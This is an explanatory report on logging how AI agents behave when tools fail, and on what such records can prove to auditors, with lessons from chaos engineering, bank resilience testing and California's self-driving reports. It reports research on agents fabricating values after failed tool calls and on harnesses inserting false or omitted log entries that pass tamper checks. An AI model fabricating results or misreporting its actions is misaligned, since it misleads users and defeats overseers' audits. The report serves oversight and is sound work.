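# Logging how AI agents behave when tools fail or data is missing, as evidence for oversight

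## Agents, tool failures and assurance records

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. It might query a database, fetch a web page or edit a file, then use the result to choose its next step. The tools are ordinary software and can fail when services go down, data sources disappear or administrators withdraw access. How the agent responds, and what it tells the person waiting for an answer, can matter more than the failure itself. Here, a failure record is a log of what an agent did and what it told people when a tool failed, data went missing or a system refused permission. A company that runs agents can keep these records and show them to outsiders as evidence that it has the deployment under control.

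### How an agent runs

*ChaosLLM*, Iannillo's paper about breaking agents' tools on purpose, describes tool use as a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of available tools, then writes an output that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding software, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the "agent harness", runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then either asks for another tool or, if it judges that it has enough information, answers the user. A tool call is one request from the agent to outside software, together with the response.

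The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, gives an example in which an agent requests a tool named `get_weather` with the location "New York". The server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, along with a field, `isError`, set to false.

The model's only information about the weather service is the text that the harness returns, so it matters which errors the harness passes on. Under the Model Context Protocol, a failure inside the tool comes back as a normal result with `isError` set to true, and the specification recommends that the client software show it to the model. A fault in the request, such as a call to a nonexistent tool, produces a separate "protocol error", which the client may show to the model or withhold. *Errors*, a page in the protocol's developer documentation,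 goes further and describes protocol errors as ones the model never sees. Anyone reading a log therefore needs to know which errors reached the model, because an agent can hardly report an outage that the harness withheld from it.

A trace logs the model outputs, tool calls, responses and final answer of one agent run in order. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent dashboard, contains a recorded example. A main agent called one tool and delegated other work to two subagents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched documents. The turn took 1 minute 37 seconds, and its trace contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. Every step has a duration and a status, and tool calls also have the tool's name, the arguments and, when available, the result. One call took 87 milliseconds and has the status "completed", but its result panel is empty because the dashboard stores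 the response for this type of tool in a different panel, next to the arguments. A hurried reader could easily mistake the empty panel for missing data.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company's description of how it set up an agent can't replace traces, because a configuration can show what the agent could do, but only a run record shows what it did. Even a run record doesn't establish what happened outside the agent. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's trace ends with the agent announcing that it has booked the flight, but someone has to check the airline's database to find out whether a reservation exists.

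### When tools fail

An interface fails when the software behind a tool returns an error or no response. For example, an airline's service may time out when a booking agent searches for flights. In *ReliabilityBench*, a test of agents under realistic stress, Gupta (2025) lists the mundane causes: a spike in response times, a dropped connection, or a limit on how many requests one customer may send.

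A data source can also become unavailable or return less than the agent asked for. For example, a shop's AI assistant might request the stock list and receive only part of it, or receive a complete copy from a cache last refreshed yesterday. Gupta's list includes truncated and stale responses, along with empty results and responses whose format changed when the supplier updated its software.

The remaining condition is a reduced permission. Suppose an administrator withdraws a personnel assistant's access to salary records. The agent may get a refusal, or it may get the record with the salary replaced by "[REDACTED]". The tool may also be missing from the agent's list, because the Model Context Protocol allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's authorization covers. In that case the agent starts its run without the tool and gets no error message, and a log that contains only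 tool calls has no entry for the lost access.

Whatever the cause, much depends on the form of the response. In a signalled failure, the response declares that something went wrong, for example with an error status. In an unsignalled failure, the response looks successful but the data is missing, truncated, stale or wrong. Take a customer who asks for the balance of a bank account. A signalled failure might look like this:

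```
{"status": "error", "code": 500}
```

And an unsignalled one like this:

```
{"status": "ok", "data": null, "message": "Query executed, no rows returned"}
```

The lower response comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,024 test items built around this distinction. The items cover eight types of failure. Two of them, server errors and timeouts, carry an error status. The other six are marked "ok": a corrupted value, an empty result, a redacted value, a response without the needed field, an outdated value, and a response cut off before the value appears.

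"No rows returned" is sometimes the right answer. If the customer had asked which payments left the account today, and there were none, an empty result would be good data. Sethi and colleagues deal with this by defining failure relative to the question. They write $V_q(z)$ for the validity of a response $z$ to a query $q$, which equals 1 when the response holds data that can answer that query and 0 when it does not. Under this definition, a status field in a log cannot establish whether a call failed, because the tool has no access to what the user wanted to know. An error status can also mislead, since a payment service may charge the card and then time out before it confirms, leaving an error in the trace even though the payment went through.

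In another item from Sethi and colleagues, the bank's system returns `#Zx!!` where the balance should be. In an honest failure report, the agent tells the user that it could not obtain the data or complete the action, and gives the true reason, which here is that the account service returned an unreadable value. Fabrication means stating a value or result as fact when no tool output supports it, such as a balance of 4,182.30 dollars. An agent can also decline to answer and still be dishonest, for instance by saying it cannot look up account balances when it has a tool for that.

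There are two things to record, the tool's failure and the agent's account of it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a tool call may fail and the model may then make matters worse by reporting an outcome it never observed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) treats an openly reported failure as recoverable downstream and a silent fabrication as unrecoverable. For example, a customer who is given an invented balance of $4,182.30 may well spend it, whereas they could have phoned the bank if the agent had said the balance was unavailable.

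### Breaking tools on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a chosen failure to see how a system responds, which is faster than waiting for tools to fail. Iannillo does this with a thin layer of software between the model and its tools, so the agent's own code stays unchanged. The layer can reject a call, delay the response, withhold it entirely, or return a result that is plausible but wrong. It creates the wrong result by taking the tool's real output and shifting a number by a random amount or changing a character in a piece of text. The result looks normal at the technical level, so only a check of its content would catch the error.

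Chaos engineering is planned fault injection in a live or near-live system to test a stated expectation about its behaviour. Netflix pioneered it for video streaming. According to *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short online statement of the method, engineers first choose a measurable output that indicates normal operation. They predict that it will hold steady, inject a fault for an experimental group, and look for a difference between that group and a control group. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), a paper by Netflix engineers, gives the example of failing every request to the bookmark service for a percentage of users small enough to limit the damage, then comparing the rate at which the two groups start streams. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024), in *Chaos Engineering*, a review of 96 academic and industry sources, describe further precautions, including thresholds that halt the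 experiment automatically and a prepared way to restore the normal state. They also describe the report that teams write afterwards, which covers the fault, the affected services, the failed predictions and how the system recovered.

In the bank example, the stated expectation might be that an agent that receives no balance tells the customer so and gives no figure. The team would blank out the balance for a few test accounts and compare the agent's answers with those for accounts where the service works. The usual indicators of a healthy system, such as response time, error rate and availability, may not reveal a fabricated balance, and the session may even look quick and successful. So a person or program has to compare the agent's words with what the tool returned.

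One clean result is also weak evidence, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task from one run to the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. If the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Gupta therefore suggests asking what share of flight bookings would succeed over 1,000 runs, with varied wording and occasional failures, rather than whether an agent can book a flight.

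### What assurance means, and who wants it

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance, a term that comes from accountancy, as "the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something" about a system or an organisation. A glossary entry on *security assurance* from the US standards institute NIST includes a definition that emphasises the result, which is grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. For a company with agents in service, the two definitions together mean giving someone outside the operating team justified confidence in a claim about the system. That person need not do the measuring, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes firms that develop AI among those who can carry out assurance. The party with the most to gain from a good result may therefore also be the one producing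 it.

NIST defines an *assurance case* as a reasoned document that connects a claim to an argument and to the evidence and assumptions behind it. For the bank, the claim might be that in October the agent told every affected customer when a balance was unavailable. Traces could be evidence for that, but an assurance case also needs someone to state the claim and explain why the evidence is enough.

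An enterprise could offer several different documents as evidence of this kind, and they are easily confused. One is the results of fault tests run before release. The testers know what the tool returned and what the right answer was, so they can count fabrications, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. However, they also choose the faults, and the test setting may differ from the one customers use.

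Logs from live operation, by contrast, record real faults and real users, but there is no list of the faults because nobody planted them. Reviewers can easily find signalled failures by searching for error statuses, but an unsignalled failure looks like any other success in the log, and a fabricated answer based on it looks like a helpful one.

People write incident reports after noticing that something went wrong. These reports can include details missing from the other two kinds of record, such as the harm done, the cause and the repair. But they cover only the failures that someone noticed and chose to write up, so a company may have few reports because its agent is reliable or because its staff overlook failures.

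These documents have different readers. The operator, the team that runs the agent, has to decide, often within hours, whether to leave it running, repair a tool, add a check or remove a permission. A customer wants to know whether to buy the service and which tasks to trust it with. Raw traces are a poor basis for that, and they may contain other customers' data. An auditor decides whether a specific claim holds for a specific period, and cares a good deal about whether entries are missing. A regulator decides whether the company has met its obligations, which in some places include a legal duty to keep logs, and whether to demand changes.

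All of an agent's overseers could receive a thick failure record and carry on as before. The record might contain only failures they already knew about. It might contain a fabrication on page 400 that nobody reads, or that somebody reads a month after the customer has spent the money. Producing the record also takes effort, and its existence may reassure people who have learned nothing from it. Each kind of evidence should therefore be judged by whether it changes what overseers know about an agent or what they do about it.

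## What a log can and cannot prove

An auditor who reads and understands every line of a bank agent's log may still not know whether the agent told customers about its failures, because the log may lack the necessary information. Fault tests are also limited, since a clean result rules out only failure rates above a certain size, and only for the kinds of fault tested.

### Claims that an auditor can check

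*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* borrows its method from accountancy. Before accountants take on an assurance engagement, they ask whether there are suitable criteria to judge against and whether they can obtain the evidence. The equivalent for an agent is to fix four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable and have named writers
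- the rule for deciding

"Our agent is safe" supplies none of these, so there is nothing to audit.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that an agent's actions within a given scope followed a policy. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

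A bank might claim that its agent "tells the user whenever a data retrieval fails". Nobody can check that as it stands, because it leaves open what counts as a failure, which months it covers and what the agent has to tell the user. A checkable version could look like this:

- **Policy, version 1:** when the account service returns no usable balance, the agent tells the customer so and gives the true reason.
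- **Scope:** every balance request that the agent made in October.
- **Records:** the agent's own log, which the harness writes, and the log of a gateway that a different team runs. The agent's requests, the account service's responses and the agent's messages to customers all pass through this gateway.
- **Decision rule:** match every failed request to a message, then apply the three verdicts.

### One claim, three sets of records

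Suppose the agent's log for October lists 2,000 balance requests. Forty failed, and after each failure the log shows a message telling the customer why. Whether the agent explained every failure is still "undecidable" from this log alone, because the harness could have left out an episode in which a 41st request failed and the agent made up a balance.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* states the general version as a lemma. If two possible histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, any decision rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other, so a rule that never errs has to return "undecidable". An honest operator with a spotless log may therefore be unable to prove such a claim from the log, because a dishonest operator could produce the same one.

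Adding the gateway's log, which lists 2,001 requests, changes the verdict to "contradicted", despite the 40 honest reports. The extra request timed out on 9 October, and the customer then received a message giving a balance of $4,182.30. Because the violation is a missing notice, this verdict requires the gateway's record of messages to be complete for the relevant period. The auditor must also know that the agent made the request. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a teaching example in which a gateway records a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log. A person could have sent it from the same account, so the verdict on that email stays "undecidable".

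The verdict would be "supported" if the gateway's log instead matched the agent's, with 2,000 requests and 40 failures, and no traffic could bypass the gateway. The gateway would also have to keep the responses themselves, because status codes alone would not reveal failures that returned no error.

Finally, suppose the logs match, but a storage migration destroyed the gateway's records for one hour on 20 October. The agent's log shows three successful requests in that hour, but the harness could have dropped a failure, so the verdict for the month goes back to "undecidable". Reporting a violation would also be a mistake, since a notice missing from the surviving records may still have reached the customer. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping problem. The gap may not be random, because an outage that takes down the account service can also stop the logging.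 The missing hour could then be the one with the most failures. The bank could drop that hour from the scope, but it would then be making a new and weaker claim.

A contradiction, by contrast, still holds when other records are lost. If the fabrication on 9 October had also happened, losing an hour of records from 20 October would not change the verdict.

### Three conditions that agents add

The proofs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assume that the agent and the team that runs it write their own records, and that they may leave actions out but never invent any. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. Under these assumptions, an auditor cannot reach "supported" unless three conditions hold.

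The first condition is coverage by a record that the agent does not write. Financial auditors can check the books against outside sources, such as confirmations from customers or banks, but an agent's log has no such counterpart by default. Without one, a claim cannot be rated "supported". In any history where the claim is true, if one more violation could occur without changing any independent record, the harness could omit that violation from the log. The auditor would then read the same records as before, but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies.

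The authorization condition applies to claims that a person approved what the agent did. In the email case, the agent sent a document to a press address after a user confirmed the action in the agent's chat window. The authorization server, the system that issues permissions, held no matching permission. The policy required an approval that included the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, but no record outside the agent's control linked the user's click to either. The proof compares the actual history with a twin history in which nobody approved sending this document to this recipient. If the independent records do not show such an approval, they can be identical in both histories, and the lemma applies again.

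An AI personnel assistant that loses permission to read a salary record might ask a manager for access. If the log entry reads only "access approved", a reviewer can't tell whether the manager approved access to one employee's salary or everyone's, so the approval has to name the record. Even then, the entry doesn't show what the manager understood they were approving.

The log must also have integrity, meaning nobody altered the recorded entries, and completeness, meaning it contains every relevant event. Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but these address only integrity. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. If an outside party also holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, the operator can't rewrite the entries up to that point undetected. But a failure that was never logged changes none of the fingerprints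 or signatures, so every check still passes.

These are necessary conditions only, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* does not test the method on a real deployment. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for the point about integrity. It gave a coding harness a hash chain over its own log, then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a ledger kept outside the harness exposed the false entries in all of them. The 14 added sentences also show that the "never invents" assumption is generous. An invented notice to a customer would fool an auditor who had only the agent's log, which is a good reason for the gateway to copy the messages too.

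A harness can lose records even when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing because of this or one other kind of rejection in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Everything in those logs was true, but a failure record based on them would have missed failures in the agent's own harness.

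None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but that same software writes it, and the other thirteen keep no such log. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code. A model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified, but the human check did not cover this property.

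In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting any logs. The outside ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An operator could still rewrite a ledger that it runs itself, so Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly.

How useful a second writer is for failure records depends heavily on where it records. In another experiment, a small program changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's log. A ledger of the traffic between harness and model contained the same false result. A separate log of the processes on the machine had the test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change.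 For the bank, this means recording the account service's response where it leaves the service, before the harness can alter it.

### What each entry must contain

A complete log can still be useless if its entries lack the right fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions that an audit of an agent needs, each to answer a different question.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | For a failed balance request |
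|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The request, its arguments and the full response |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, retries and any switch to a backup source |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the policy? | Whether the response was usable, and what the agent told the customer |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from customer to agent, tool and account service |
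| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later edits: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed |

If a policy depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant log entries, then provably nobody can decide compliance from the log, however many events it contains. A bank could keep ten million entries and still be unable to tell from them whether its agent reported failures honestly to customers, if the log format has no field for the agent's messages.

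Context is among the dimensions that existing tools neglect most, and much of a failure record belongs there. Suppose a balance request times out, the agent tries again, and then it reads yesterday's figure from a cache. If the log contains only the final, successful step, the answer looks normal. A log that shows no retry is also ambiguous, because either the agent didn't retry or the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem open.

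Delay is probably not the main obstacle to logging. The paper cites a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, which added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But its authors built that program themselves, and they have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. The framework also covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. That includes "Send a notice after every error status" but excludes "Give the true reason", because someone has to compare the meaning of the message with what went wrong.

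*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) offers a more compact test, an "evidentiary-adequacy criterion" for yes-or-no findings about specific events. A record can support such a finding only if it has a *typing*, which assigns events to the legally relevant category, and the *relation* between events on which the finding depends. Four findings illustrate this: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human was able to intervene, whether an information barrier held, and whether delegated authority was valid when it was used.

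The information barrier is the clearest example of a control that a list of timestamped actions can't verify. One agent may read confidential documents about a merger, and another may send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed. The barrier fails only if information from the documents reached the messages, and the list doesn't record that link, even if it is tamper-evident.

The criterion applies to fabrication. For example, a log might show a successful balance request at 10:02 and a message giving a balance at 10:03. To find out whether the agent made up the figure, an auditor needs to know whether the response held a usable balance (the typing) and whether the message relied on that response or on another source (the relation). Even a log that records both is not sufficient, because an operator can label events falsely or leave them out.

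Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records companies already keep contain the typing and the relation. A planned experiment would test this with three panels of experts. The first would get only action logs, the second would also get the links between events, and the third would get the logs, the links and the legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is false or trivial. As of July 2026, the experiment had not taken place.

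The experiment can address only the practical version of the objection. The criterion is also nearly true by definition, because Janssen's bare log lacks, by assumption, the facts that each finding depends on, and no panel of experts can change that. The criterion is still a useful check on a log design, since it predicts that a company will gain less and less from logging more events if it never adds the missing labels and links.

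### What a clean fault test shows

Janssen's criterion leaves out statistical questions, such as how often an agent misreports a failure. Fault tests can answer these, within limits. Let a trial be one agent run with one injected fault, and let a bad outcome be a fabrication or a false account of what went wrong. If bad outcomes occur with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

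$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Seeing no instances of a behavior in 300 trials puts its rate below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models, where zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

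Rarer problems take many more trials to detect. If an agent's bad-outcome rate is 1%, it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing no bad outcomes below 5%. At a rate of 0.1% it takes 2,995, and at 0.01% it takes 29,956. Small differences between low rates are even harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 trials with no bad outcomes is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps to tell the two rates apart.

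The bound also assumes independent trials, but ten runs of the same task with the same fault are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ measures how similar outcomes within a group are. If $\rho$ is 0.1, 300 trials made up of 30 tasks with ten runs each are equivalent to roughly 158 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model that includes the similarity directly.

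Published results can leave the unit of counting unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four cases of a more harmful response among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, so Kaur points out that the rate per response cannot be recovered, even though responses are what users receive. A bare "0%" is even less informative, because without a denominator or a rounding rule it may not mean zero events, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes.

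A test can also come back clean because the checker missed something. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that whenever a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly it looked. For agents, searching for error statuses would not be thorough enough. Kaur suggests a positive control, a model already known to show the behaviour. A fault-testing team could run an agent known to fabricate through the same tests, and if that agent also gets a clean result, the tests can't be relied on to detect fabrication.

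### From test rates to field rates

Even a large, independent and well-checked test applies only to the mix of cases in it. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which used language models to produce engineering models, had no failures in 604 cases. It puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of four language models. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking test conditions to deployment, a clean test puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, because all the harmful cases could come from inputs that are very rare in the test but common in real use.

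Fault injection has long had a way to supply that link. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, combined the results of injected faults with a description of how faults actually occur. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, developed estimates based on stratified sampling, which means sampling each class of fault separately. In its simplest form, the calculation for an agent is a weighted average:

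$$\text{field rate} = \sum_i f_i\, b_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of real failures that are of type $i$, and $b_i$ is the rate of bad outcomes when that type occurs.

Suppose signalled errors make up 90% of a hypothetical bank agent's failures, and the agent misreports 0.5% of them. The other 10% are truncated responses, and it misreports 30% of those. Its overall misreporting rate in the field is $0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 3.45\%$. In 10,000 failures, that means 45 misreports from signalled errors and 300 from truncated responses. If the test suite contains only signalled errors, the measured rate will be about 0.5%, a seventh of the true figure. More trials would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 3.45%.

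A suite with equal numbers of both faults would err in the other direction, giving an overall rate of 15.25%. Statistical testing of software therefore tries to represent every scenario of use at its real frequency, as the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) explains. The alternative is to test each type of fault separately, publish each rate and weight the rates afterwards. A customer with different data sources can then use different weights.

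The same sum shows how much an untested fault could add to the field rate. Suppose the bank knows that 10% of failures are truncated responses but has never tested them. The agent might misreport none or all of them, so the field rate could be from 0.45% to 10.45%. If the bank then ran 100 independent trials with truncated data and saw no bad outcomes, the rule of three would put $b_i$ for that fault below about 3%. Truncated data would then add at most about 0.3 percentage points, for a field rate of no more than about 0.75%. Running 100 more trials with signalled errors instead would barely narrow the original range of 0.45% to 10.45%.

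The weights are harder to get than the rates because truncated responses look like successes in the logs. A bank that counted only error statuses would put the share of truncated responses at zero and arrive at the same 0.5% as its test suite.

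## Fault testing and failure reports in other industries

Software companies, banks and makers of self-driving cars were recording how their systems fail long before anyone deployed an AI agent, and some must show those records to a regulator. Their experience is the longest-running evidence on whether these records help overseers.

### Software operations

Netflix runs its service on rented cloud servers, which can disappear without warning. Its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down servers while they are serving customers, so that every team has to build software that survives the loss. Netflix (2011) also described Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of an Amazon availability zone, a separate group of data centres. The engineers expected services to rebalance without users noticing or staff stepping in.

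Once Netflix could lose a single server without disruption, it faced harder failures. A faulty server might keep running but return errors only some of the time, or respond successfully but so slowly that other services timed out. Netflix built another program, Latency Monkey, to imitate this by adding delays. Teams that test agents may well go through the same stages, since a tool that returns an error is much easier to imagine and simulate than one that works only partially.

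The published principles of chaos engineering turned this practice into a general method. Under these principles, besides comparing results with a control group, engineers should prioritise faults by likely impact or frequency, experiment on live traffic where they can, and automate the experiments to run continuously, since results go out of date as the software changes.

Netflix reported feeling "much more confident" about handling failures, but that is its own impression of its work. The engineers who caused the faults also read the results and repaired the software, so they did not need a record that an outsider could judge.

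Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 unplanned failures reported by users of five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. Of these, 92% came from mishandling errors that the software had explicitly signalled. The original fault was often survivable, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing or nothing. In some cases a developer had left the error handler empty.

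*An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems* concluded that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures it examined. The logs usually held enough information to reproduce a failure. The paper's public dataset gives the root causes and symptoms of each failure, so outsiders can check the diagnoses.

This is a good argument for testing agents with plain error messages, even though such tests look too easy. It doesn't show that unsignalled failures are rare or harmless, because the sample contains only failures that users noticed and reported. A database that returns an old value without an error may never prompt a report. The 92% figure also doesn't measure how often software mishandles a signalled error, because the sample leaves out all the errors that the software handled correctly.

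### Banks and their supervisors

Since March 2022, UK financial regulators have required banks, insurers and some other firms to test how well they would withstand disruption. Each firm identifies its important business services, such as payments, and sets an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. It then tests whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios, such as the loss of a supplier or a data centre.

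The firm writes a self-assessment that records the tests, the weaknesses they revealed and the lessons learned, and its board has to approve it. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require the firm to keep each version for at least six years and to give it to the supervisor on request, but not to submit it automatically.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Authorities also select some firms for a tougher test, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. Afterwards the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings, a repair plan and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation, which confirms only that the firm ran the test properly, so a firm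 can receive one even if the test exposed serious weaknesses.

Little is public about what supervisors do with this material. The Financial Conduct Authority published general observations on firms' preparations in 2024, and the Bank of England publishes anonymised themes from its programme of simulated attacks. Other firms can learn from these publications, which don't show whether a particular test record changed a supervisor's decision. Test results are also hard to compare because UK firms set their own tolerances. If one bank allows four hours without payments and another allows two days, both can report that they stayed within tolerance after very different tests.

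### California's disengagement reports

California's records are public, so more is known about their use. From September 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's roads had to report "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as deactivations of the autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Each year, companies reported the type of road, who or what initiated the disengagement, whether the car had a driver, and a plain-language description of the cause for each disengagement. They also reported how many miles each car drove autonomously each month.

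Several studies have used these disengagement reports. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) modelled the reliability of self-driving cars using data from a period when 34 manufacturers reported disengagements. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used language-processing software to extract causes and effects from reports released between 2014 and 2020. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the descriptions from 2023, then labelled the groups by hand.

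All of them depended on the companies' own short descriptions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the published data doesn't identify the underlying cause of a failure, although someone with access to the test logs could find it. If a company wrote that its car had failed to detect a cyclist, for example, a reader couldn't tell whether the camera was dirty or the software was at fault.

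There is little evidence that the reports led the regulator to act. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in June, lists only two actions against manufacturers since the state first allowed these cars, both after collisions. In one, a Pony.AI test car's driving system shut down because a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and the car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds. A yearly count of disengagements would have given this shutdown the same weight as any other. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may have used the reports in ways it did not publicise.

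In April 2026 the DMV abolished disengagement reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, had questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary, and that other measures have a more direct link to safety. The companies had an obvious interest in dropping an embarrassing number, but independent researchers had criticised it too. Several narrower reports replaced it:

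| Report | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and some deployed vehicles |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
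| Collision | A crash that federal rules require companies to report | Testing and deployment |
| Mileage | Total miles driven | Testing and deployment |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | Testing and deployment |

According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports for test vehicles began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports for deployed vehicles were due by 30 September. There is therefore very little experience by which to judge the new system, though it was designed to address some known faults in the old one.

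### Agreeing on what counts

Under the old rule, a driver's takeover counted if safe operation required it, and someone at the company decided whether it did. The DMV's own statement of reasons describes the requirement more broadly than the regulation defined it, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary or routine ones. Two companies with identical cars could have filed quite different totals by reading the rule differently.

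A company could also change its disengagement total by changing the car. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the threshold for an automatic disengagement may change. Software that keeps driving for longer in a confusing situation would disengage less often but might be more dangerous. The same problem arises if an operator counts how often an AI agent gives up and asks for help, because an agent that guesses would score better than one that reports that data is missing.

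The hard-braking rule leaves less room for judgement, since a computer can apply it to the car's speed data. However, braking hard may be the right response to a child in the road. The DMV revised its proposed threshold partly because it feared that reports of harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public. It also dropped a plan to make companies explain the causes of each braking event, after objections that this would take too much manual work, but it can still ask about particular incidents. It seems reasonable to do the same for agents, with software collecting the routine fields and people investigating selected cases.

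The system-failure report still depends on the company's judgement about why the driver took over. But companies now fill in templates with defined fields and units, and the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists nine cause codes, including software, hardware, weather and loss of communication. A company testing with a driver must also tell the DMV when it had no system failures in a month, so the department can distinguish that from a missing report.

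### Counting failures against use

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the lowest disengagement rate of any manufacturer in 2019 as 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. However, the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) states that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Part of the problem is that companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. Suppose company A drives 900,000 miles on freeways, with one disengagement per 10,000 miles, and 100,000 miles in cities, with ten per 10,000. It reports 190 disengagements. Company B has half A's rate on both kinds of road, but drives 900,000 miles in cities and 100,000 on freeways. It reports 455 disengagements, so its overall rate is more than twice A's even though its cars do better on both kinds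 of road.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such counts reflect both a system's behaviour and its operating conditions. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and test strategies. They could also do difficult testing outside California, on private roads or in simulation, and none of this testing entered the reports.

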